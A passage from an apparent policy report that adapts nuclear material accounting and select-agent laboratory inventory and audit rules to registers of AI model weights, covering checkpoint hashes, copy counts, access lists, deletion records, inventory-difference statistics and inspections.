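The most exact unit for AI is the distinct file. A program can compute a hash from the file, a short string of characters that identifies it. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single number in the weights produces a different one. Researchers already use hashes to identify models. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), a study of how edits to a model's weights affect its reasoning, lists every checkpoint and includes a manifest with a hash for each file. For some models, it releases identifiers and hashes without the weights. A developer could give an auditor the same information, and the auditor could then check a file against the register without keeping a copy of it.

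A hash identifies a checkpoint more exactly than any scale at a nuclear site measures material, but this exactness is also a weakness. If an engineer saves the same model at lower numerical precision so that it runs faster, or trains it for another hour, its hash changes even though it remains about as dangerous. A pathogen strain, by contrast, keeps its name through many small mutations. A checkpoint inventory therefore needs to record which model each checkpoint came from as well as its hash.

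Other methods may help with files that the register doesn't list. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermarks, which are patterns that developers embed in a model's weights, and new ways to tell whether one model is a further-trained version of another. Researchers developed both with published models in mind, but either could in principle identify a modified stolen copy if investigators obtained it.

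A list of hashes shows a developer which checkpoints it has but not where they are. To know where they are, it has to count stored copies, as a laboratory counts vials. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) already commits its signatories to "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" (weights) through a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them. The commitment covers unreleased weights. The European Commission says the chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

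The registry in the code covers much less than a laboratory's records do. It covers where the weights are and includes alerts if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. It does not call for records of where each copy came from, the purpose of each use or what eventually happened to the copy, and it does not specify hashes. A company could meet this part of the code with a list of servers, without knowing which checkpoints were on them.

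Defining one stored copy is also hard. Large storage systems automatically duplicate files across disks, and backups add more copies. Training runs also produce many restart checkpoints, most of which may last only days. If each of these needed its own entry, staff would soon stop trusting the register or stop filling it in. Under a rule like the one for the 14 vials, all the copies in one storage system, or all the restart checkpoints from one run, could share a single reference number with a count, and the software that saves and deletes them could update the count.

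### Running copies as working stock

A running copy resembles working stock in most ways. Staff make it from a stored checkpoint for a current job and use it constantly, and it disappears when the machine shuts down. A company with a popular product may run many copies, and the number changes from hour to hour with demand.

Much like the select-agent rules, the Code of Practice separates stored weights from weights in use. Its registry covers stored weights. To protect weights in use, companies decrypt them only into non-persistent memory, run them on confidential-computing hardware where appropriate, and limit how much data can pass through the interfaces to them.

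Working stock is often a diluted form of what is in the freezer, but a running copy is the complete model. Unless special hardware protects it, the running copy is also decrypted, while the stored copy is encrypted, so anyone who can read the machine's memory can take the whole model. Dilution gives a laboratory only limited protection because bacteria grow back, so the select-agent programme relies instead on controlling the rooms and the people. A developer that left running copies out of its register would need equally strict controls, with a list of the machines that may run each hazardous checkpoint and the programs that may start it.

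A researcher could also easily stretch the exemption by loading a helpful-only model once, leaving the file on a server for a year and still calling it part of an ongoing project. A limit like the laboratories' 30 days would help. If nobody used a temporary copy for a month, the software would either delete it or add it to the register.

With those conditions, it seems safe enough not to list every running copy from minute to minute. But a blanket exemption would be a mistake, and it would be better to follow the nuclear practice. The developer could leave short-lived copies out of the daily records but list every copy running at the time of an inventory. This would take much less work than counting culture dishes, because the software that assigns jobs to machines must already track what is running where.

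Such a list would include only copies started through that software. It would miss unauthorised copies, so it could not support the international checks proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

### People and programs

Access is easier to count than copies, because somebody has to grant it. Under the Code of Practice, companies should authorise only the people and software that need to reach unreleased weights, and check the list at least every six months. Anyone who might reasonably get access to the weights, or to the systems that control access, should have a background check. Laboratories also use an approved list and background checks.

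In a laboratory, a person has to open the freezer, but at an AI developer, an automated testing program may read a model's weights many times a day. Anyone who can edit that program can make it do something else with the weights, so a register that lists the program but not its editors would understate the number of people with access.

An access list can't replace a list of copies, because if an engineer makes an extra copy and then leaves the company, the engineer's name comes off the list but the copy stays on the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone who has had access to the weights can copy them without the physical limits that apply to fissile material, so former access matters as well as current access. The most workable inventory probably has one entry for each distinct checkpoint, listing its hash, its ancestry, its stored copies, the machines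 that may run it, and everyone who has or once had access.

### A certificate for a checkpoint

Deleting a checkpoint is like destroying laboratory waste. For waste, the Federal Select Agent Program requires a validated method, but the laboratory doesn't have to revalidate it in-house or sign an inactivation certificate. Deletion should require more paperwork, because one forgotten copy is as good as the original. A deletion record could identify the checkpoint by its hash, list each copy, and give the date, the method and the name of the person responsible. It would show that the listed copies were gone, but not that there were no others.

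A company may not be able to remove one file from an old backup without destroying the rest. International safeguards have a category for a similar situation. When a state considers that recovering nuclear material from residues is not practicable for the time being, it can report the material as "retained waste", which removes it from the area's inventory but keeps it under safeguards. A checkpoint in an old backup could likewise be taken off the active inventory but still be tracked.

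A checkpoint that has lost its dangerous abilities and stays in use is closer to an inactivated sample, and the select-agent procedure for those translates fairly well. The developer would validate its removal method by trying to bring the abilities back, for instance with further training on the dangerous subject. A senior scientist would sign off after the test and before the checkpoint left its protected systems. Laboratories have to validate a method again before using it on a more concentrated sample, and a developer ought to do the same before using it on a more capable model. Checkpoints are easier to test in one respect, because a result for one copy holds for every copy with the same hash, while a test on one vial leaves some doubt about the next.

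The test would be weaker evidence than it is in biology. Bacteria that don't grow under good conditions are very probably dead, but testers who fail to revive a model's abilities may just not have tried hard enough or long enough. Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should match the skill of the likely misusers and test safeguards against further training. That is a sensible minimum, but someone who steals the weights can keep trying for as long as they like.

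For this reason, the exclusion of weakened strains may be a better model than the inactivation certificate. An exclusion requires evidence of how hard it would be to restore the danger, and a government decides instead of the scientist who did the work. An ordinary safety-trained model would presumably not qualify, since a thief can undo the safety training. A model that never learned the dangerous subject might have a better case. Anyone who added or restored the dangerous abilities would create a new checkpoint that belonged on the register.

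The Code of Practice also lets a company drop the code's security measures for a model once anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, because a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker model. This exemption has no real parallel in biology, where laboratories must secure anthrax even though it also lives in soil. Companies would have to compare models separately for each danger, because a model can be worse than a public one at most things and still contain more information about viruses.

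## The material balance and its margin of error

Once a nuclear site has chosen its unit, it can check for missing material much as a shop does a stocktake, in which staff add deliveries to the opening stock, subtract sales and compare the result with what is on the shelves. But a plant that turns uranium into fuel has to weigh and analyse powders, liquids and scrap instead of counting tins, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Its accountants have to know how large a mismatch these errors could produce before they can tell whether a mismatch might be theft.

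### Closing the books

The site first chooses the area it will account for, which may be the whole plant or one production line, and sets the start and end dates of the accounting period. Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the fuel manufacturer Westinghouse, describes this as drawing a box around a problem in space and time. If uranium goes missing, the accounts can show only that it left that area between those dates. Smaller areas and shorter periods would narrow the search, but the paperwork soon costs too much.

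Staff then measure everything that crosses the boundary. A container can need three measurements: the weight of the contents, the share that is uranium, and the share of the uranium that is uranium-235. Twenty kilograms of powder that is 87.5 per cent uranium, enriched to 93 per cent, contains 20 × 0.875 × 0.93 = 16.3 kilograms of uranium-235. An error in any of the three carries over into the recorded amount.

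At the end of the period, the plant stops to count its material. It sets a cutoff for both the material and the paperwork, so that staff neither miss a batch nor count it twice. They drain or clean out the equipment as far as they can and measure what is there, along with any other material that is not under seal. The NRC's 1995 guidance for sites with the most dangerous holdings, *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, rejects accounting "by difference", in which staff skip an awkward measurement and enter whatever figure makes the books balance, even after a theft.

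The site can now calculate the inventory difference (ID), which international inspectors call material unaccounted for:

ID = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 800 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, receives 400 and ships 420, so its books show 780 kilograms. Staff find 779.4, which makes the inventory difference (ID) 600 grams. A positive ID means there is less material than recorded, and a negative one means there is more. The plant then corrects its books to match the count, so the next period opens with 779.4 kilograms and nobody expects to find the other 600 grams in later counts.

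Sites that hold formula quantities must take a physical inventory at least every six months and calculate the inventory difference (ID) within 45 days of starting the count, according to the eCFR. A newly licensed site must take inventory every two months, at least three times and until the NRC is satisfied with its performance. On the six-month schedule, if someone stole material the day after an inventory, more than seven months could pass before the next ID was ready.

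### Why the difference is almost never zero

At a site that holds only items, such as sealed fuel rods, the inventory difference (ID) should be exactly zero. The NRC treats any other result there as a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the bookkeeping is poor. The same would apply to an inventory of checkpoints. Plants that process loose material expect a nonzero ID, which can be positive or negative.

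Discrepancies in the material balance come from measurement error and also from material that stays inside the equipment. Uranium coats the walls of pipes and vessels and collects in filters and ducts. Staff can estimate this "holdup" with radiation detectors from outside, but not very precisely. The plant appears to lose material while holdup builds up unnoticed, then to gain it back when somebody cleans the equipment a year later.

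Scrap is also hard to measure. It includes chips, cuttings and spoiled batches, in which the uranium may be spread so unevenly that a small sample is a poor guide to the rest. If the standard deviation of a scrap measurement (roughly, the typical size of its error) is above 5 per cent, the site generally has to recover the uranium within six months of the end of the inventory period. Dissolving the scrap allows a much more accurate measurement. If the new figure differs from the old estimate, the accountants have to allow for the correction when they judge the current ID, because the error dates from an earlier period.

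Errors in the closing stock also affect the next period. If staff overstate the closing stock by 50 grams, the ID is 50 grams too low. The same figure then becomes the opening stock, so the next ID is 50 grams too high. For this reason, Coleman expects a healthy series of IDs to zigzag around zero. A series that stays on one side suggests a faulty instrument, an unmeasured loss, or theft.

### How large an error to expect

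The standard error of the inventory difference (SEID) is the size of ID that measurement error alone would typically produce. To estimate it, accountants need to separate two kinds of error that add up differently.

Random error varies from one weighing to the next, so much of it cancels out. Systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose a plant receives 400 one-kilogram containers and its scale has a random error and a systematic error of 0.1 per cent each, or 1 gram per container. Over 400 containers, the random errors add up to only about 20 grams, because their total grows with the square root of the number of measurements, while the systematic errors add up to 400 grams.

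Systematic error can still cancel if the plant weighs its shipments on the same scale. If it ships 420 one-kilogram containers, the systematic error applies only to the net flow of 20 kilograms and falls to 20 grams. Combined with the random errors, this gives an SEID of about 35 grams, leaving aside the stock on hand. If the plant had weighed the outgoing containers on a second scale, equally good but separately calibrated, the SEID would be about 580 grams.

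In practice, many plants cannot use one method throughout. Uranium often arrives as a fluoride in steel cylinders and leaves as oxide pellets inside fuel rods, and each form needs its own weighing, sampling and analysis. Coleman therefore sorts the material into groups that staff measure in the same way and combines the errors as follows:

SEID² = sum over all groups of [r² × (sum of the squared masses of the items) + s² × (opening + additions − removals − closing)²]

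Here r is the random error and s is the systematic error, both as fractions of the amount measured. The last bracket covers only the material in that group. Plant operators can also use the formula to see which instruments contribute most to the uncertainty and so which to improve.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the plant knows its own instruments. Under the eCFR rules for formula quantities, staff must regularly test them against standards traceable to national ones. If a result is so far off that chance would produce it only once in a thousand tests, they must stop using the instrument for accounting until it is back under control. The NRC expects at least eight control measurements in each check for bias, and monthly checks of the most important instruments unless they have proved very stable.

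### Active inventory and the 0.1 per cent limit

At these sites, the SEID must be below 0.1 per cent of the "active inventory". The eCFR defines this as the sum of the opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock, excluding "common terms", which are values that appear more than once and come from the same measurement.

For the plant in the example, the sum is 800 + 400 + 420 + 779.4 = 2,399.4 kilograms, and 0.1 per cent of that is about 2.4 kilograms. The sum includes the same uranium when it arrives, when it leaves and perhaps while it is in stock, because each measurement adds its own error to the ID.

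The active inventory excludes common terms because their errors cancel. If 500 kilograms sat in sealed containers for the whole period, the plant would use the same old measurement in the opening and closing stock, so any error in it would appear on both sides of the subtraction. Excluding that material would lower the active inventory to 1,399.4 kilograms and the limit to about 1.4 kilograms. Excluding common terms can only lower the limit, so 2.4 kilograms is the most the rule could allow this plant.

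Leaving the common terms in can badly distort the accounts. When Coleman did so in a test model, the active inventory came out about 150 per cent too high and the SEID nearly as much. The ratio of the SEID to the active inventory can still look acceptable, so a manager who checked only that percentage might not notice that the inflated SEID had made the plant much less likely to investigate a loss.

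The NRC based the 0.1 per cent limit on what instruments can achieve, not on the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. An earlier rule from the 1970s amounted to about 0.125 per cent of active inventory, and the NRC says it tightened the limit because measuring equipment had improved. Because the limit is a percentage, the permitted error grows with a plant's inventory while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, which is a problem at the largest plants.

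### When a difference leads to an investigation

A site with a formula quantity must investigate and report an ID that exceeds both three times the SEID and a fixed amount, which is 300 grams for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium and 200 grams for plutonium or uranium-233. The fixed amount keeps small plants with very precise instruments from having to investigate differences of a few grams. The site must also investigate and report an SEID that reaches 0.1 per cent of the active inventory, even if the ID is small.

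The plant in the example has an ID of 600 grams. If its SEID is 150 grams, three times that is 450 grams. The ID exceeds both 450 and 300 grams, so the plant has to investigate. If the SEID is 250 grams, the limit is 750 grams and the plant does not have to investigate. The same amount of uranium is unaccounted for, but 600 grams is within the range of error expected with the poorer measurements.

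Using three times the SEID keeps false alarms rare. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and the plant has estimated them correctly, measurement error alone would produce an ID beyond the limit, in one direction or the other, about once in 370 inventories. At a large plant, however, this leniency can let a serious loss go unnoticed. Suppose someone steals 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a full formula quantity, from the plant in the example. On average the ID will be 5 kilograms, but measurement error will push it up or down. The chance that it exceeds the limit depends on the SEID:

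| SEID | Limit (three times the SEID) | Chance that a 5 kg loss exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 450 g | practically certain |
| 1 kg | 3 kg | 98% |
| 1.4 kg | 4.2 kg | 72% |
| 2.4 kg | 7.2 kg | 18% |

With the largest SEID the rule could allow, the limit is higher than the loss, and the test would miss the theft more than four times out of five. To catch it 95 per cent of the time, the plant would need an SEID of just under 1.1 kilograms, less than half the permitted maximum. A plant with a tenth of the active inventory could have an SEID of no more than 240 grams and would be almost certain to notice the same loss.

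Scale was a problem under the older rules too. According to the NRC, a small plant had to keep its IDs below a few hundred grams, while a large one could operate with IDs above 5 formula kilograms. A 1987 reform gave all plants with formula quantities the same target of detecting an abrupt loss of 5 formula kilograms. Since the six-monthly balance cannot always detect such a loss, the reform relied on more frequent tests inside the plant.

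If an ID fails the first test, the plant also compares it with its own past IDs. It calculates the standard deviation of IDs from similar periods, and must investigate further and report to the NRC if the new ID exceeds three times that figure. Past IDs vary with holdup and mistakes as well as measurement error, so the comparison is fairer to a plant whose equipment retains a lot of material, but also more forgiving of one whose books have always been poor. The NRC limits this leniency by requiring that the earlier periods had much the same throughput, equipment in use and processes.

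An ID below the limit does not prove that nothing is missing. If someone took 600 grams while errors elsewhere made the stock look 600 grams larger than it was, the ID would be zero. The NRC warns that even a zero ID is no evidence that a theft has not occurred. An ID above the limit shows only that measurement error is an unlikely explanation. The plant then has to find the cause, which is often an error in its records or material left in its pipes.

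Slow theft is easier to detect if the accountants add up IDs over several periods. Suppose the SEID is 250 grams and an employee takes 400 grams in every six-month period. In any one period, the ID has only about an 8 per cent chance of exceeding the 750-gram limit. But after four periods the employee has taken 1,600 grams, while the limit for the combined ID is 3 × 250 × √4 = 1,500 grams, because independent errors add up more slowly than a steady loss. Westinghouse's plant uses this kind of cumulative check, according to Coleman. The example slightly understates the check's sensitivity, because part of the error in one ID cancels in the next. Even so, it would take about two years before the combined ID was more likely than not to exceed its limit.

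### Two measurements of one shipment

When material moves between sites, the shipper records what it sent and the receiver measures what arrived. The difference between the two figures is useful because they come from different laboratories. If a plant weighs everything that comes in and goes out on a scale that has read 0.1 per cent too high for years, the error might cause no trouble in its own books, but another site would have a good chance of noticing it.

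The NRC expects the receiver to check the items and seals within 24 hours and the gross weight within 72 hours. Laboratory analysis of samples can take up to 30 days, or longer for scrap. The site must then investigate if the difference between the shipper's and receiver's measurements exceeds both twice its standard deviation and the larger of 0.5 per cent of the amount or 50 grams.

Suppose the shipper reports 20,000 grams of uranium-235 in a shipment and the receiver finds 19,880. The sites have to investigate a difference only if it exceeds both twice its standard deviation and 0.5 per cent of the shipment, which here is 100 grams. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 30 grams, the difference has a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²), or about 42 grams, so the first limit is about 85 grams. The difference of 120 grams exceeds both limits, so the sites have to find out why. A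 difference of 90 grams would exceed only the first, so they would not have to investigate, even though measurement error could not easily explain it.

Coleman's companion note on shipments, also from 2023 and with the same main title, covers cases where a receiver doesn't know how accurate the shipper's measurements are. Coleman suggests doubling the receiver's variance (the square of its standard deviation) if both sites use similar methods. Audits of the shipper would show whether the assumption is fair. Coleman also recommends comparing individual batches, because a mistake in one can go unnoticed in the total for a large shipment.

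Under the NRC guidance, the receiver first looks for simple errors, such as swapped digits, then checks its calculations and measures the material again. If that does not resolve the difference, the shipper does the same. If the sites still disagree, they send samples to a referee laboratory, and unless their contract says otherwise, both normally record whichever of their two values is closer to the referee's. They should finish the investigation within three months, or within 30 days if the difference is above 5 formula kilograms.

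Small differences also matter if they are repeatedly in the same direction. If their net total over six months exceeds one formula kilogram or 0.1 per cent of the material received, whichever is larger, the receiver has to look for a bias in the measurements. For the plant in the example, which received 400 kilograms, the limit would be one kilogram. These rules apply to weapon-usable material. At commercial plants that handle low-enriched uranium, a statistically significant difference becomes a safeguards concern at 500 grams of uranium-235.

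### Watching the process between inventories

Prompt detection helps staff investigate an alarm as well as catch a thief. The NRC notes that soon after an alarm, memories are fresh and staff can still remeasure the material. After several months, the plant may have shipped the batch or mixed it with others. The 1987 reform therefore placed more emphasis on anomalies in the production process and less on periodic inventories.

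Even people who run the periodic balance doubt that it is much use for detecting theft. Coleman writes that a very large ID at a US plant is more likely to mean that the accounts have failed, for instance because someone left out a whole type of material, and considers the yearly balance closer to a quality check than a method of detecting losses. This judgement concerns commercial plants that take inventory once a year. The balance for formula quantities, done every six months, is somewhat quicker but would still be a poor alarm.

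Process monitoring divides the plant into smaller steps, which the rules call unit processes, and tests each one during production by comparing what came out with what should have come out, given what went in. Some tests are small material balances, and others use measurements the operators already take, such as liquid level or density, flow rate or the number of pellets. Unlike the plant-wide inventory, these tests may use modelled figures for parts of the process that are hard to measure.

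For Category IA material, the most sensitive kind, the tests must have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 5 formula kilograms within three working days. For Category IB, the limit is seven calendar days. The period starts when 5 formula kilograms of material become accessible, meaning that someone could take it without leaving obvious damage. The NRC generally counts a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through fitted gloves, as accessible because staff routinely change the gloves and pass bags out of it.

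To reach 95 per cent, a plant works backwards from the loss it wants to detect. If 5,000 formula grams go missing, the test results will scatter around 5,000 grams, and 95 per cent of them will be higher than 5,000 minus 1.65 standard deviations. The plant sets its alarm at that level:

alarm limit = 5,000 g − 1.65 × standard deviation of the test

If the standard deviation is 850 grams, the alarm limit is about 3,600 grams, and a false alarm is extremely unlikely. If the standard deviation is 2,000 grams, the limit falls to 1,700 grams, and about one test in five will raise an alarm when nothing is missing. These false-alarm rates assume that the test averages zero when nothing is missing.

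Poor measurement therefore has opposite effects in the two systems. In the six-monthly inventory, a larger error raises the limit, so the plant has fewer investigations. In process monitoring, a larger error lowers the limit and causes more false alarms. Somebody has to resolve each one, which gives the plant a strong reason to improve its measurements. The NRC sets no maximum error for these tests because false alarms limit the error in practice, but it advises plants not to split a process into smaller steps if doing so would push the standard deviation above 850 grams.

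All this depends on an honest and accurate estimate of the standard deviation. If the plant underestimates it, the alarm limit is too high and the chance of detection falls below 95 per cent. The NRC therefore wants plants to compare recent results with the estimate they used to set the limit, and to update their limits at least once a year.

The plant also has to investigate smaller discrepancies that exceed both 25 grams and three standard deviations, and to look for trends across repeated tests. These checks give it some chance of noticing a series of small thefts. Research operations that process less than 5 formula kilograms in any seven-day period are exempt from the three-day and seven-day tests. They instead have to balance their books by batch or monthly, and investigate if the differences over an inventory period add up to more than 3 formula kilograms. Sealed items have separate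 checks based on samples.

Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher (2014) go much further in *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting*, proposing that every country update its nuclear records daily, take physical inventories more often and eventually track its most sensitive material almost continuously. They think the necessary technology is largely available and blame institutional inertia and politics for the lack of progress. That may underestimate the problem at processing plants, because daily records are only as accurate as the measurements behind them. The paper also calls for more research on measuring material during processing.

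### The two assumptions behind the equation

The inventory, the shipping comparison and process monitoring all assume that material is conserved. Apart from slow, predictable radioactive decay, uranium-235 does not appear in a pipe or vanish from a sealed can. If the four terms do not add up, either a measurement is wrong or some material is somewhere else. In a reactor, fission uses up uranium-235 and neutrons turn other uranium into plutonium, so the accounts need a calculation of what the reactor consumed and produced. The rules for formula quantities do not apply to power reactors, so staff who follow them can treat the total as fixed and look for the cause of any change.

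The other assumption is that a thief has to remove the material. Someone who studies a container of plutonium, photographs it or learns how to make more does not change the balance. Accounting can detect a theft only because the plant no longer has what the thief took, and a large enough loss will show up in the measurements.

A thief can try to hide missing material by substituting something else. If an employee replaced high-enriched uranium with the same weight of low-enriched uranium, the total weight would not change. The NRC therefore requires plants either to control any convincing substitute or to use tests that would detect the swap. If low-enriched uranium is available, a test must be able to measure the change in enrichment. Even with a substitution, the theft removes uranium-235 from the plant, whereas copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place.

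## How the records are audited

The inventory difference (ID) is the amount on the books minus the amount counted, so an employee who can alter either figure can hide a theft, for instance by overstating a container's contents by the amount taken. Nuclear sites and biological laboratories therefore check how their own staff keep the records, and government inspectors check the sites and laboratories.

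### Guarding the books at a nuclear site

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material* requires a site with a formula quantity to be able to detect false records that a single employee in any job could use to conceal a theft. The site must also be able to detect false records by two people working together, if one has accounting duties and the other has responsibility or control in both accounting and physical protection. The second person might be a manager who can correct the books and authorise entry to the vault. The rule does not address larger conspiracies, so a site could comply and still be vulnerable to three people acting together.

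Sites get much of their protection against false records by dividing up the work. The accounting staff must be independent of production, because production managers have an incentive to explain away a discrepancy rather than stop the line. Each person's or unit's work must also check another's. For example, one technician weighs a container, another confirms the weight, and a clerk who never handles material enters it in the books. Anyone who gives a false figure then risks being contradicted by the other two.

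Whenever material moves between areas of a plant with different custodians, the site needs a signed document giving the full quantity. If the vault custodian signs out 20 containers and the production custodian signs for 19, staff know where to look for the missing one. The site must also keep track of the transfer forms, since otherwise somebody could hide a transfer by throwing away its form.

Staff may check an item by sampling only if they have measured its contents and somebody has independently confirmed the measurement. Without independent confirmation, a false figure would stay in the records for as long as the seal stayed intact. The item must also have a tamper-evident seal, sit in a vault or similarly protected area, or be in a capsule that nobody could open without leaving permanent, obvious damage. Small laboratory samples follow simpler rules.

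At least every 12 months, the site must have an independent assessment of how well the whole system works. The assessment covers any outside laboratory that measures material for the site, unless that laboratory already has to follow the same measurement rules. The assessors also document what managers did about earlier recommendations, so managers have to explain any problem they ignored the year before.

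### How many items to check

A plant with thousands of sealed containers can't check all of them every few days, so it checks a sample. The sample must have at least a 99 per cent chance of revealing a loss of items totalling 5 formula kilograms across the plant, but the regulation doesn't set a sample size.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 sealed items of 0.5 formula kilograms each. A thief would have to take ten of them to collect 5 formula kilograms. If staff check n items at random, the chance that they miss all ten gaps is:

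(1,000 − n)/1,000 × (999 − n)/999 × … × (991 − n)/991

The first fraction is the chance that one missing item goes unchecked. The second is the chance that another does too, given that the first did, and so on for all ten. Their product is just above 1 per cent with 367 checks and just below it with 368, so the plant needs to check 368 items.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the items, because the fewer items a thief needs, the easier they are to miss:

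| Formula kilograms in each item | Items that make up a 5 kg loss | Items to check out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 368 |
| 1 | 5 | 601 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 900 |
| 5 | 1 | 990 |

A plant whose items differ in size would therefore have to check the larger ones more often. The calculation also assumes that staff choose items at random and that the thief can't find out or influence the choice, which is another reason to separate the people who check the material from those who handle it.

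The time limit depends on how easily a thief could reach and carry the items. For Category IA, the most sensitive material, the plant has 30 days if items are in a vault or a permanently controlled area, but three working days if they are elsewhere in the secured part of the plant. For Category IB, the limits are 60 days and seven days. Checking 368 items every three working days means checking about 123 a day, so a plant has a strong reason to keep its containers in the vault.

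Audits also detect smaller thefts, but more slowly. If somebody takes a single half-kilogram item, a sample of 368 items has about a 37 per cent chance of including the missing one. If staff draw a new random sample every month, the chance of detecting the theft exceeds 99 per cent after 11 months. The regulation allows that delay because one such item is a tenth of a formula quantity.

Losing one copy of a hazardous checkpoint is as serious as losing all of them. To have the same 99 per cent chance of detecting one missing copy among 1,000, a developer would have to check 990, and might as well check them all. Software makes this practical. A server that reads one gigabyte a second can recompute the hash of a 5-terabyte checkpoint in less than an hour and a half. One such server would take 58 days to check a thousand copies, but the servers that hold the copies can each check their own.

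Checking every listed copy would show whether all of them are present and unaltered, but not whether a thief has made another one.

### Inventory audits in laboratories

Laboratories that hold select agents audit their stocks mainly when something happens that could make their records inaccurate. The Code of Federal Regulations requires "complete inventory audits" of the affected agents in long-term storage when a collection moves, when the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of it) arrives or departs, and after a theft or loss.

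The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* lets laboratories decide how thorough a "complete" audit should be. It describes an audit as examining a large enough part of the collection to verify that the inventory controls work. After a freezer failure, staff might count full racks and confirm a small number of vials. Before a planned move to another campus, they have time for a more thorough count. If a collection shares its storage with other samples, staff may have to check every vial.

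A table accompanying the guidance suggests how much to check in each case:

| Event | What to check | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or loss | Every sample in the investigator's collection, and any other stock in the same freezer or space | Within 48 hours |
| An investigator joins, leaves or hands over a collection | Every sample in the collection, and every sealed container for tampering | As soon as practical |
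| Planned move to another building or campus | Every sample that staff have handled since the last inventory, and every sealed container | After the move |
| Other move to a different registered area, planned or in an emergency | 10% of the unsealed stock, and every sealed container | After the move |
| Another laboratory worker or support employee leaves the registration | 10% of the samples that the person worked with, and every sealed container | As soon as practical |
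| Emergency move within one registered area | Nothing, if there is no evidence of theft or loss | Does not apply |
| Destruction of agents | Every sample due for destruction | Not specified |

The 10 per cent check is a weak test for theft. Suppose a departing technician has taken one of the 1,000 vials they worked with. A check of 100 vials has a 10 per cent chance of finding the gap. If the technician took ten vials, the chance would be about 65 per cent, whereas the nuclear rule would require 99 per cent. One vial is enough to grow more, so the nuclear logic of looking for a large total loss doesn't apply. A 10 per cent check would reveal sloppy records, though, because errors would probably affect many vials, and this is close to the purpose of an audit stated in the guidance.

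Once laboratory staff have verified a box of archived vials, they can close it with tamper-evident tape and later check only the tape, which saves a lot of counting. However, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, government inspectors may require staff to open any or all of these boxes and count every vial. This safeguard is useful because the vials would otherwise never be recounted, even if an employee had miscounted them or removed one before taping the box.

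Between these events, the laboratory must inspect itself every year, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*. It should also have a written inventory policy that names who is responsible for the inventory and sets up an internal audit system. The policy must cover what happens to a collection when its investigator retires, dies or goes on sabbatical.

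### Approved people and entry logs

The other half of the laboratory's records covers people. In its background check, called a security risk assessment, the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars a person from access. Approval lasts three years. At the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people were approved, or about 40 for each registered organisation.

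In 2024 the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law barred. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and three were unlawful users of controlled substances. Four appealed, and none succeeded. A search like this cannot identify someone with a clean record who later decides to steal, so the laboratory depends on its own controls to guard against that.

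One of those controls is the entry log. For each entry to a room that contains select agents, the laboratory records the person's name, the date and time, and the name of any escort. An auditor can compare the log with the list of approved people and with the inventory. If the inventory records that someone took a vial from a freezer on a day when the log doesn't show that person in the room, at least one of the records is wrong. The log doesn't show what a person did after entering, so it can narrow down the suspects after a theft but can seldom prove that someone committed it.

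### Government inspectors at nuclear sites

Before a site has any nuclear material, its operator must submit a plan describing how its accounting will meet the rules, and the NRC must approve it. The site must keep records for at least three years, in enough detail for someone else to audit them. NRC inspectors can visit to examine the material and the records, and the NRC can order the site to repeat its physical inventory. The site's own staff still take most of the measurements.

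Separation of duties suits a system whose main concern is an employee who steals from an otherwise honest company. International inspectors also have to consider that the operator, or the government behind it, may be diverting the material. A government that removed 8 kilograms of plutonium could overstate its remaining stock by 8 kilograms, and its books would balance. Separation of duties would not catch this, because everyone doing the checking could be under the same orders.

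The IAEA compares what a country declares with what its inspectors find. Krawec (2026) describes the process in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Each site submits a physical inventory listing, which itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and exact location, along with any changes since the last report. The agency then evaluates the material balance using these declarations and data its inspectors have collected on site.

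The inspectors' own measurements matter because a government could remove plutonium in more than one way. Suppose a site declares 200 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each, and the government has emptied eight of them. Inspectors who measured 20 containers at random would have about a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one, and would need to measure 62 to reach 95 per cent. If the government had instead removed 40 grams from every container, measuring any one of them would be enough, but only with an instrument accurate enough to detect that 4 per cent was missing.

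The IAEA combines inspections with countries' own reports and other sources, such as trade data, news and scientific papers, and draws a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because these separate sources are checked against each other. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with everything else the agency knows, and the person who writes it can't know all of that.

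### Government inspectors in laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when it had 230 registered organisations. CDC conducted 119, APHIS 24, and the two agencies did 53 together. That is fewer than one inspection per organisation, and some were for new applicants or for laboratories that wanted to add rooms.

Laboratories usually have a full inspection when they renew their registration. Between renewals, the programme aims for at least one verification visit, which focuses on the areas most likely to have problems. Inspections range from a day with one or two inspectors to a couple of weeks with as many as ten. Inspectors work through checklists, examine the laboratory and its inventory records, and interview staff. For toxins, they may also examine the quantity staff recorded for each vial after its last use. Inspectors can arrive without warning,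 and in 2017 the programme decided to make all its verification visits unannounced.

The most thorough outside criticism came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because CDC and APHIS ran it and both had their own registered laboratories. Many of the experts GAO consulted doubted that an agency could oversee itself impartially.

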